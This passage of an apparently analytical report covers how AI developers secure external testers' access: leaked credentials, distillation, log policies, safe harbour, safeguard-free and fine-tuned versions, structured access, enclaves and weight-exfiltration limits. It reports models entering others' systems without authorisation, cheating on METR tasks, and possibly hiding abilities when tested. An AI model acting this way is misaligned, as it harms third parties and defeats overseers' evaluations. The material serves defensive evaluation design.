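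Least privilege probably would have stopped this group. If an account is approved for one model, the server should refuse its requests for any other model, even when the user knows the address. Expiry wouldn't have stopped them, and a search for dormant accounts would have found nothing, because the login was valid and its owner was still using it for work.

Anthropic probably wouldn't have caught the group by checking its requests for signs of hacking either, because the members avoided cybersecurity questions and built simple websites instead so that they wouldn't be noticed. Anthropic would have had a better chance by comparing the accounts that used the model with the list of people allowed to use it, which doesn't require reading any requests.

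*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on developers' internal security, puts leading developers at roughly level 3 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A system at that level can likely stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not states. On the reported facts, Anthropic's vendor environment fell short of that level, because the group needed only an insider's login and a good guess to get in. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Access is much easier to track when the tester is a five-person nonprofit.

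### What answers can leak

Even a tester who stays within the permitted access can take something valuable. The main worry is distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. The copy doesn't contain the original weights and will usually be worse, but its maker avoids much of the cost of research. Answers are more useful for this training if the interface also reports token probabilities, which show how likely the original model was to produce other words. Reasoning traces also make the answers more useful.

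Hurel and colleagues list smaller leaks too. Researchers have recovered parts of GPT-2's training text by querying the model. Characteristic answers can reveal which model is behind an interface, even when testers are supposed to know an unreleased model only by a codename. A rival could probe an unreleased model to find out what it does well. Thieves might also want a tester's list of prompts that defeat the safeguards more than they want the model.

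A contracted tester has little reason to copy the model, so someone with a stolen or forgotten key is more likely to do it. If the model is already released, the key gains them little, because anyone can buy access. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek, for example, concerned misuse of its ordinary API, not a break-in. A tester's key is more useful when it gives access to an unreleased model, or to an interface that shows reasoning and probabilities only to testers.

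Tests for rare answers and long agent tests need a great many requests, as copying does, so a volume limit low enough to prevent all copying could also prevent these tests.

The developer can instead look for patterns in the tester's prompts. A test often repeats the same tasks many times, while someone copying the model wants as many different prompts as possible. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing prompts for such patterns, along with a contract clause against collecting answers to train a copy. They also suggest watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the model's answers. A watermark may help the developer prove copying later, but it won't prevent it. To review patterns, the developer needs to know something about what the tester asks.

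### Who may read the logs

Developers can find incidents in old logs that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four cases, but nothing else as serious.

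Anthropic had the evidence of the January case for about seven months before anyone found it. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office saw nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the cases.

People can review a log without reading all of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic dealt with a gap on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The company's review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.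 Testers who worry about confidentiality may be reassured that people read only 92 transcripts, though software still had to process the others. Anthropic also concluded that it probably had other gaps it didn't know about.

An outside tester has good reason to keep its questions from the developer, which could train the next model on them. OpenAI itself advises testers to use private or newly written tasks, because a model that was trained on the tasks will seem more capable than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model trained to refuse the questions would look safer than it is.

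Logs also let the developer see findings before the tester has checked them. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of them. A developer following such a test through its logs could start preparing a response to a result that the tester is about to correct.

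The two sides could settle this conflict in several ways:

| Arrangement | Does it reveal a stolen key? | Does it reveal misuse or copying? | Does the developer's staff see the test questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps full logs | Often | Often, if someone reviews them | They can |
| Developer keeps only metadata | Often | Mainly through volume and timing | No |
| Tester keeps the logs | If the tester looks | If the tester looks, and is honest | No |
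| Disclosure on a trigger | If the trigger covers it | If the trigger covers it | Only after an alarm |

Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as the time, the key, the network it came from, the model version and the length of the answer. If requests suddenly come from an unfamiliar network, someone may have stolen the key. But metadata alone can't show whether a request was for a test task or for help with a real attack.

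A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice needs the tester's consent to keep full logs. But the code's rule mentions only inputs and outputs, so it seems to allow the developer to keep metadata without consent.

Contracts between developers and testers are mostly private, but terms for business customers show what is possible. Anthropic now keeps data for 30 days for some customers whose data it previously didn't store, then deletes it unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Reviewers can't alter the log that records each time they open the data, and eligible customers can get their own record of this access. Terms like these wouldn't stop the developer from reading test questions, but they would make it harder to do so secretly.

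Another Anthropic scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets the customer keep the logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. When Anthropic's automated systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This would protect a tester's questions well. But a small nonprofit would need somebody to answer alerts at night, and if the tester itself were misusing the model, the alert would go to the tester rather than to Anthropic.

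An honest, well-staffed tester can also be too slow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Under trigger-based disclosure, the developer's software scans each request and discards the text unless an agreed rule applies. If one does, named people on both sides review the flagged part. A rule that flags any hacking would go off constantly during a test of hacking skills. Rules make more sense when they flag things the test should never involve, such as requests from an unknown network, a subject outside the agreed purpose, or commands aimed at a real company's servers.

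For most hosted tests, it seems best for the developer to keep the metadata, the tester to keep the full logs, and both to agree on what triggers disclosure. The case for letting the developer store the full logs is stronger when the tester has a version of the model that will answer anything. Under any of these arrangements, the tester has to place some trust in the developer, because the model processes the questions on the developer's servers. A developer could record the questions after promising not to, and the tester would have trouble finding out. A sealed environment could remove much of this problem.

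### When the developer can cut off its critics

A developer that can cancel a stolen key can also cancel the key of a tester whose findings it dislikes. It may cancel a tester's key by accident too, because an automatic system that looks for attacks will flag many in a safety test.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research. The usual terms of service banned attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so researchers who tried this could lose their accounts or face legal action. In March 2024 the same researchers published an open letter, with more than 350 signatories, asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith researchers.

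Under the proposal, the developer makes a legal promise not to sue researchers who follow established rules for reporting flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend or slow down the accounts of vetted researchers. In the United States, the legal promise mainly concerns the federal law against computer hacking and a copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks.

Because criminals can call themselves researchers, Klyman and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers could approve researchers beforehand, or at least examine suspensions that seem unfair. The protection would also cover only people who obey the law and the reporting rules, and a court could check afterwards whether they had.

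That works well for lawsuits, which can wait until the facts are known, but less well for suspensions. A developer that sees an account producing working attack code may have only minutes to act, and it can't tell whether the researcher or a thief is using the key. A firm promise never to suspend vetted researchers would also make their keys more attractive to thieves.

The Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* records that OpenAI extended its protections to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. At that point, Meta and Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed stress tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise.

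Klyman and colleagues report that Anthropic later began paying rewards for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous questions. These rewards encourage one useful kind of research, but they don't protect researchers who study other problems, such as political bias. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues still found no major developer with comprehensive protections for researchers.

Others have since tried to write common rules. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, calls for standard ways to report flaws and stronger protections for researchers, according to the Knight Institute. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, has drawn up a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. The framework, which protects researchers only where developers adopt it, builds on the US Justice Department's decision to stop prosecuting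 good-faith security research under the federal anti-hacking law.

These proposals are mainly for researchers with ordinary accounts. A tester with a contract already has permission to attack the model, but the developer may still be able to end the tester's access early. Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour provisions among their contract clauses but don't specify when a developer may do this.

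One solution would be to set different rules for pausing a tester's access and ending it. The developer's security staff could pause a key immediately for any reason on an agreed list, such as signs of theft or an agent outside its sandbox. They would have to restore it within, say, two working days unless an independent reviewer agreed that the reason was sound. If the developer ended access anyway, the tester could publish that fact and whatever it had found so far. The developer could still choose not to invite the tester next time, and that prospect may put more pressure on an organisation that depends on voluntary access than the risk of losing a key during a test.

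Governments can also make a developer cut testers off. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order restricted who could use the models, which is different from a legal duty to be able to shut a model down completely.

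*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, among early testers, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. A safe-harbour promise from Anthropic couldn't have overridden the order. A tester outside the United States that relies on an American developer's servers would benefit from saving its own records every day and designing tests that yield something publishable even if access ends halfway through.

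## Fine-tuned versions and versions with safeguards removed

Many tests of dangerous abilities require more than access to the public model, so developers sometimes give testers temporary access to an altered one. They may turn off the filters, supply a version that doesn't refuse requests, or let testers fine-tune their own version. A version fine-tuned by a tester can remain on the developer's servers long after the tester's access key has stopped working.

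### Filters, refusals and retraining

When a chatbot won't help with a pathogen, either a filter has blocked the request or the model has been trained to refuse it. The developer can switch off the filter for a single account without changing the model's weights, and can quickly switch it back on, but the model may still refuse.

Charnock and colleagues describe a helpful-only model as one that was never trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines it by its behaviour and says only that it is produced by "post-training methods", meaning training after the main run. That could also include a model that was trained to refuse and then trained to stop refusing. Testers should ask which kind they have, because the extra training might also have changed the model's abilities.

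With fine-tuning, the tester chooses what the model learns, and neither side knows exactly how the result will behave until somebody tries it.

| | Filters off | Helpful-only version | Tester's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Programs around the model | The weights | The weights |
| Who decides how it behaves | The developer | The developer | Largely the tester |
| How to end the loan | Switch the filters back on | Remove the tester's permission | Remove permission, then delete the version and any copies |

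A contract for "safeguards off" access should specify which safeguards are removed, since a helpful-only model behind an active filter can still look safe. Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests and the model refuses 90% of the rest, so that one dangerous request in 100 gets an answer. A tester who can only try the whole system sees that 1% but can't tell how much each layer contributes. If the two layers work independently, turning the filter off raises the figure to 10%, which is closer to what someone who stole the weights would get before any retraining.

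### What a tester can learn

A helpful-only version shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI gave helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to a panel of biology experts, who tested their own scenarios from start to finish. They scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

Testers who fine-tune a model go further, as a determined misuser would, and Charnock and colleagues write that this gives a more reliable upper bound on the model's abilities. "Upper bound" overstates the result, because a successful run shows only that the model can reach at least that level. Somebody with more money or better data might get further.

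Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities if they fine-tune it on examples that contain the answers, because this teaches the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. To guard against this, testers can keep the test questions out of the training data. They can also train a weaker model on the same examples. If the weaker model improves just as much, the ability probably came from the data.

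Testers can also use fine-tuning to check whether ordinary customers might damage a model's safety by accident. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes measuring a model's fairness, robustness and compliance before and after fine-tuning. This comparison is most useful for models that customers can fine-tune. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends fine-tuning access for testers of those models.

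### Hosted fine-tuning, step by step

In hosted fine-tuning, the training runs on the servers of the developer or a cloud company such as Microsoft, which hosts several OpenAI models. Terms for business customers describe the usual process, but a tester's contract can change any step.

1. The tester uploads training data, which Microsoft describes as pairs of prompts and completions. The host now has a copy. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or an expiry date set by the customer arrives.
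2. The host screens the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data fail, training doesn't start, and the customer learns which categories caused the problem.
3. The host runs the training and holds the weights throughout. It may also save checkpoints along the way, and OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists separate commands for granting and removing permissions on them.
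4. The host checks the result. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its use if too many replies are harmful. Customers can't change the threshold, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict.
5. The host stores the new version under its own identifier, which on Microsoft's service combines the base model's name with the number of the training job. The tester gets the name but not the file. In its terms for some hosted models, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the Model Catalog*, the company rules out downloads.
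6. The tester sends requests to that identifier and keeps the replies. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* reserves the version for the customer whose data produced it. The host may keep logs as well, by default for up to 30 days at OpenAI.
7. Somebody deletes the version. Microsoft lets the customer do this at any time, and OpenAI stores the data of a fine-tuning job "until deleted".

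Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, and screening of training data is imperfect. The screening can also be too strict for testers, since a test of dangerous abilities may need data that the screening is designed to reject. To allow such a test, the developer has to waive the checks in steps 2 and 4, the only points at which the host examines what the model is learning or has become. The developer should record the waiver with the fine-tuned version so that nobody later mistakes that version for one that passed.

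Fine-tuning also makes it harder for testers to keep their material secret. OpenAI offers outside assessors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't store prompts and replies, but its ordinary fine-tuning service isn't eligible. A tester that kept its questions private in an ordinary test may therefore have to leave a file of its most sensitive examples with the developer. OpenAI doesn't train its models on such data unless the customer agrees, but a thief or an investigator could still obtain the file.

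### Why cancelling the key isn't enough

A fine-tuned version of a model is stored under an account, and cancelling an access key doesn't delete it. Suppose a nonprofit trains a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cancels the researcher's key when the test ends. If the nonprofit's account stays open and a colleague later gets a new key for another project, that key may also work on the old version unless the developer has restricted access.

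Each version needs its own access list and its own logs. Fifty people might safely use the base model when only two should use the version trained on pathogen data. The logs need to name the specific version, not just the base model, so that after an incident the developer can tell which one produced the harmful reply.

On Microsoft's service, customers can also fine-tune a version that is already fine-tuned. One test can therefore produce several related models, and deleting the first doesn't necessarily delete the others. The developer needs a register that records which model each version was made from.

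Fine-tuned versions can remain in use after their base model retires, so the end date can't simply be the base model's retirement date. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models, which for GPT-4.1 means 14 January 2027. But it defines "shutdown" as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, and some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards. The date can also depend on the host. Microsoft supports running fine-tuned versions after the base model has retired, as its employee davevoutila (2026) describes in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Whether a legal duty to shut down a model covers these versions is a separate question.

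Who deletes the version also matters. A tester that can delete it at any time can protect its data, but could also destroy the evidence of its own misuse. If the developer deletes it first, nobody can check a finding that the developer disputes. Hurel and colleagues list sandboxed fine-tuning as a control, but have no separate entry for versions created during a test.

A contract could fill that gap by separating the end of access from deletion. On the last day, the developer would remove everyone's access but keep the version sealed for perhaps 90 days, opening it only if both sides agreed. It would then delete the version, its checkpoints, any models derived from it and the uploaded data, and give the tester a record of the deletion. The tester would still have to trust that the record was accurate. The drawback is that a dangerous model would exist for about three months longer than the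 test requires, which may be too long for a version that is good at designing attacks.

### Documented cases

For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let organisations that worked on cybersecurity and biosecurity test models both with and without safety mitigations. The UK institute got more access, including to helpful-only versions with some guardrails removed and to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off selected mitigations and enforcement so that the institute could attack parts of the system separately. The institute has also tested agents with their cybersecurity filters disabled.

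Before METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, as well as access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). METR doesn't define "railfree", but the word suggests a model without guardrails. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as having High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, so any API key to the railfree version needs close protection.

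Even with this access, METR couldn't determine how capable the model was because, as with GPT-5.4, cheating distorted the results. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take humans about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Removing safeguards addresses refusals, but a model can still distort a test in other ways, such as by cheating.

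None of these accounts mentions a tester fine-tuning the model. The best-documented case of fine-tuning to look for dangerous abilities involves gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could train them to a High level of ability in biology or cybersecurity. Its own staff did the training, and outside assessors reviewed the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the training process in response to the review and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. But the assessors couldn't run a different attack to see whether OpenAI had missed something.

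The terms of such access restrict what testers can publish. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI released, a model version's outputs are confidential if that version isn't public when the tester wants to publish. For an ordinary pre-release model, this restriction largely ends at launch. A helpful-only version normally never launches, so on a plain reading its outputs stay confidential unless OpenAI approves their release in writing. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

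METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledges OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The dispute over wider fine-tuning access

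Many safety researchers have no contract for special access and depend on the fine-tuning that developers sell to everyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found in its *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) that the models available for fine-tuning lagged well behind the best ones. Anthropic offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku when its leading model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI offered it for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, but not for GPT-5.

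OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. A researcher who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on 5 January will have nine days to study it before the base model shuts down. Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI explained the closure to developers by saying that its newer models need less fine-tuning. Researchers still need to fine-tune those models to find out how well their safety training survives further training, even if a business that wants better customer-service replies may not.

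Other programmes for researchers also limit what they can do. Anthropic gives outside safety researchers about $1,000 in free use, but its standard usage policies still apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). OpenAI's early-access terms for safety research prohibit using a model's outputs to train another model. Read literally, this would stop a researcher from training even a small filter to recognise the model's dangerous replies. OpenAI may also review researchers' prompts and end their access without notice.

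Developers have reasons to be cautious about allowing fine-tuning. It counts as write access, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the riskiest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester's training data, and any ways the tester finds around the safeguards, could help attackers if they leaked. Fine-tuning at scale also takes money and staff time. OpenAI justified its approach to gpt-oss by saying that few outsiders had the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. A hosted service could supply the infrastructure, but not the expertise.

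The risk of misuse that outside testers add depends on how many people can already do the same things. Suppose 1,000 employees can train a developer's models, and the developer gives 20 vetted outsiders hosted access. If each outsider is as risky as an employee, the total risk from people with access rises by 2%. If each is five times as risky, because outsiders' computers are easier to break into, it rises by 10%. A fine-tuning service that is safe enough for outsiders could offset some of this increase, because it would also limit what a dishonest or hacked employee could do.

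Fine-tuning a model for a test is more useful if people who want to misuse the model could fine-tune it too. They certainly could if the developer publishes the weights, and the developer can't take the model back afterwards. When a developer plans to publish the weights, outside testers should therefore be able to do their own fine-tuning before release, as well as review the developer's. The same argument applies when a developer sells fine-tuning to the public.

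If customers can't fine-tune a closed model, misusers would have to steal its weights to do so, and testing a helpful-only version already shows much of what they would gain. A helpful-only version is also easier to control, because all testers use the same one and the developer has no separate copies to track. The main reason to also allow fine-tuning is that a helpful-only model may still hide its abilities when a task looks like a test. Fine-tuning it to do its best on similar tasks could bring those abilities out, so a developer should be more willing to allow this when a model's test results look suspiciously weak.

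## Studying the weights without taking them away

Meta released the full weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the weights appeared on BitTorrent. US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had vetted the researchers, and whether it had considered giving them an API or a sandbox on its own servers instead. They called the leak predictable, but accepted that a full copy allows research that closed models don't easily permit.

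Meta couldn't recall the copies of LLaMA, add safeguards to them or see how people used them. The model also had few safeguards to begin with. The senators complained, for example, that it would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a single mistake of this kind creates risks everywhere, indefinitely. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let outsiders compute with a model's weights without holding a copy.

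### Structured access

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) made an early case for this approach. Developers could treat an AI system as a tool that people use through controlled interactions, and not only as information to share. The controls are meant to stop users from doing harm with the system or getting around its restrictions by modifying or rebuilding it. Shevlane thought this worked best in the cloud, where the developer can better control use and prevent changes.

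Testers often need to provoke harmful behaviour and modify the model, the two things structured access is meant to prevent. A developer that wants to keep its weights in-house therefore has to decide which restrictions to lift, and for whom.

Kembery and colleagues describe such decisions in terms of access rules, each covering a group of people, an aspect of the model and a style of access. For example, one rule might let vetted testers read activations but not change them, while another might let the public only send prompts. They warn against treating access as a single scale from closed to open, partly because users can sometimes work out one part of a model from another. They acknowledge that most claims about the risks of each style rest on theory, and want testing organisations to measure how much each style helps people break safeguards. They suggest that, in the longer term, developers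 build more interfaces they can later withdraw, such as hosted fine-tuning.

### What researchers do with a model

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out how much access to models safety research needs. They collected 66 papers published since 2020, recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied, and interviewed 12 researchers.

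| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Open-source model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models do what users want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on alignment and interpretability relied on an API alone. Company researchers used their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers, but academics had such access in only one of 18. These proportions partly reflect how Bucknall and Trager chose the papers. They started with publications from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited those, so people with inside access were bound to feature heavily. APIs in early 2023 also offered less than they could,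 which helps explain why no paper relied on one alone.

Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they pursued. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they could use. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then heard from several sources that the model had never been trained that way. A paragraph of documentation would have prevented this mistake, whereas a copy of the weights would not have.

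Most evaluation work at the time required little more than the ability to send many prompts, preferably with some fine-tuning. Interpretability research required far more access. One interviewee said, "You'd need everything," though another thought that researchers could map parts of a model without seeing the exact numbers.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API", separate from the commercial one if security requires it. It would offer token probabilities, fine-tuning, details of the model's training, continued access to old versions, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. This core list doesn't include activations or gradients. The people they interviewed considered interpretability too immature to support confident safety claims, so there was less reason to expose the most sensitive parts of a model. That reason is weaker now that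 Anthropic has looked inside its own models and found signs that they were aware of being tested but didn't say so.

### Reading activations through an interface

An interface for studying a model's internals can work much like an ordinary API. The tester sends a prompt together with a short program that specifies which layers of the network to read or change. The server carries out those instructions while running the model, then sends back the result. Tlaie and Farrell point to NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric as projects that help outsiders examine large models in depth.

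The developer has to decide how much detail to return. Raw activations are risky because they can give away the weights. Many layers of a network multiply a list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to produce a new list, y = Wx. Suppose x and y each contain 16,384 numbers. A tester who reads both for 16,384 suitably different inputs can arrange the readings in two tables, X and Y, and solve for the weights:

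W = YX⁻¹

At two bytes per number, these readings take up about 1.1 GB, and the matrix they reveal takes up about half that. Repeating this for every such matrix would reconstruct a large part of the model. In practice, rounding would make the result less exact, and an interface may not expose both a layer's inputs and its outputs. Even so, a developer can't assume that activations are harmless just because they aren't weights.

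Gradients vary more in size. A gradient with respect to the input, which testers need to search for prompts that break safeguards, has about as many numbers as the input's internal representation. A gradient with respect to the weights has one number for every parameter, so it is as big as the model itself.

A safer interface runs the analysis where the model is hosted and returns only the conclusion. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some feature of the network from its activations. A tester could train one to detect whether a model identifies a conversation as a possible test, and receive a score for each conversation without seeing the activations. Testers can also switch off part of a network and observe how its answers change, without seeing the numbers in that part.

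Such an interface could provide much of AL3 access, but it would still reveal something about the model's design. One interviewee thought it would necessarily disclose the number and sizes of the model's components. The interface works only for experiments its builders anticipated. A tester with a new idea has to wait for the developer to add a function, or ask to run its own code beside the weights.

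### A secure room or a remote login

It may be safest to run that code on the developer's premises. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing because the developer keeps full control of the weights while the tester can examine them thoroughly. But they consider it unfeasible for now, because governments might see visits by foreign inspectors as espionage and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to set the rules. In the meantime, they suggest voluntary visits.

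Their objection applies mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. A developer and a nonprofit in the same country can agree on a visit by contract, and some testers already work on site at developers. Capacity is a more general problem, because each visit requires a room, supervising staff and the testers' travel time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems*, a 2025 paper on privacy technology, argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler procedures and technical infrastructure that scales.

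A developer can also run a remote environment, where the tester logs in to a machine on the developer's network and runs its own programs while the weights stay on the developer's side. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because the tester can run arbitrary processes on the model without copying its parameters. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access as including full access to the weights, so a contract for white-box access should state whether the tester may copy anything.

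Remote logins bring back the risk of stolen keys. Tlaie and Farrell rank the threats by the attacker's resources and by how deliberate the attack is. They range from somebody accidentally posting a key in public to a state using an undiscovered software flaw to steal the weights, or inferring secrets from a computer's timing and power use. Besides least privilege, they recommend separating the test network from everything else and limiting how much data can leave.

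With either the room or the remote login, the developer's administrators control the machines and can read whatever the tester brings. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, a 2025 position paper, argues that good testing must protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods are weakest at protecting the tester's.

Tlaie and Farrell consider several technical solutions, including homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it but is far from practical for large language models. In March 2025, they judged secure enclaves the most promising option, though they didn't yet know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

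### An enclave session, step by step

An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Every time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data.

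*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and a tester can use this to hide their secrets from each other. In a design that stores the weights encrypted, a session would run as follows.

1. **Loading.** The developer puts an encrypted copy of the weights on the machine and keeps the decryption key on its own server. One side, the host, starts the enclave and pays for it.
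2. **Measuring.** As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
3. **Checking.** Each side sends the enclave a random number and gets back a signed report, the attestation. It contains that number, the hashes and a one-time public key. The random number shows that the report is new. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and refuses to continue if any differ.
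4. **Releasing the key.** The developer's server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's one-time public key, so only that enclave can open it. The weights become readable inside the protected memory. The tester sends its questions in through a similar encrypted channel.
5. **Approving the code.** Each side reads the other's programs and approves them. Nothing runs until both have agreed.
6. **Running the test.** The enclave runs the approved code and sends out only the agreed output, to one side or both.
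7. **Ending.** The enclave shuts down and its memory key disappears. The encrypted copy of the weights is useless without the developer's key, which the developer can refuse to release again.

The approval step creates a problem when the programs are secret. A developer may not want to show how it runs its model, and a tester may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would contain basic mathematical operations, which can't send anything out.

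Withholding the key prevents the next session but doesn't stop one in progress, because the key is already inside the enclave. In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, only the host can switch the enclave off. A developer that isn't the host could require the enclave to request permission every ten minutes, for example, and erase the weights if none arrives. The tester can confirm this rule beforehand because it is part of the measured software. But a brief failure at the developer's end could ruin an overnight test.

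Attestation identifies the software but not necessarily the model, so a developer could load a safer version than the one it plans to sell. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a hash of the model before the test, which would reveal a later swap. The tester would still need evidence that customers get a model with the same hash.

### How much can leave

An enclave or remote environment has to let some results out, or the tester would learn nothing. A dishonest tester, or a thief with the tester's login, could try to send the weights out through the same channel. Limiting the output rate makes this slow, because the time needed is the size of the data divided by the rate.

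If the environment limits outgoing data to 10 KB per second, copying out a 1 TB model (a trillion parameters at one byte each) would take about three years. A 40 MB set of test transcripts would take about 67 minutes. LLaMA's 65 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would have taken five months.

However, a thief doesn't need to take an exact copy or use only one connection. Ordinary compression saves little space because trained weights look almost random, but rounding every parameter to half a byte halves the file and often does only modest damage to the model. The thief could also use several accounts, or train a smaller model inside the environment to imitate the large one.

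| What leaves | Size | One channel at 10 KB per second | Ten channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| Weights rounded to half a byte | 500 GB | 1.6 years | 58 days |
| A small imitation | 10 GB | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Test transcripts | 40 MB | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |

The rate limit should therefore apply to the whole project, not to each account. Even then, 10 KB per second adds up to 24 GB over a four-week test, enough for the small 10 GB imitation twice over. A cap on the total data taken out would be stronger. A 1 GB cap would leave room for 25 sets of transcripts but not for the imitation.

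These limits also affect what an honest tester can study. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token, the activations for one token take up 3.3 MB. At 10 KB per second, sending out the activations for a 1,000-token conversation would take almost four days, while sending out a probe's scores for the same conversation, at two bytes per token, would take a fifth of a second. The developer can combine a strict output limit with deep access if the tester's analysis runs in the same environment as the model.

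The limit on data leaving the enclave has to count every byte, including approved results, because a thief could hide pieces of the weights in the last decimal places of thousands of scores. It can't protect short secrets, such as a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards or a page of instructions for a weapon, because they fit under any cap that lets out useful results. It also protects the weights only if it applies to all outgoing data, and someone could bypass it by breaking the enclave's security or walking out with an unencrypted disk.

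### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

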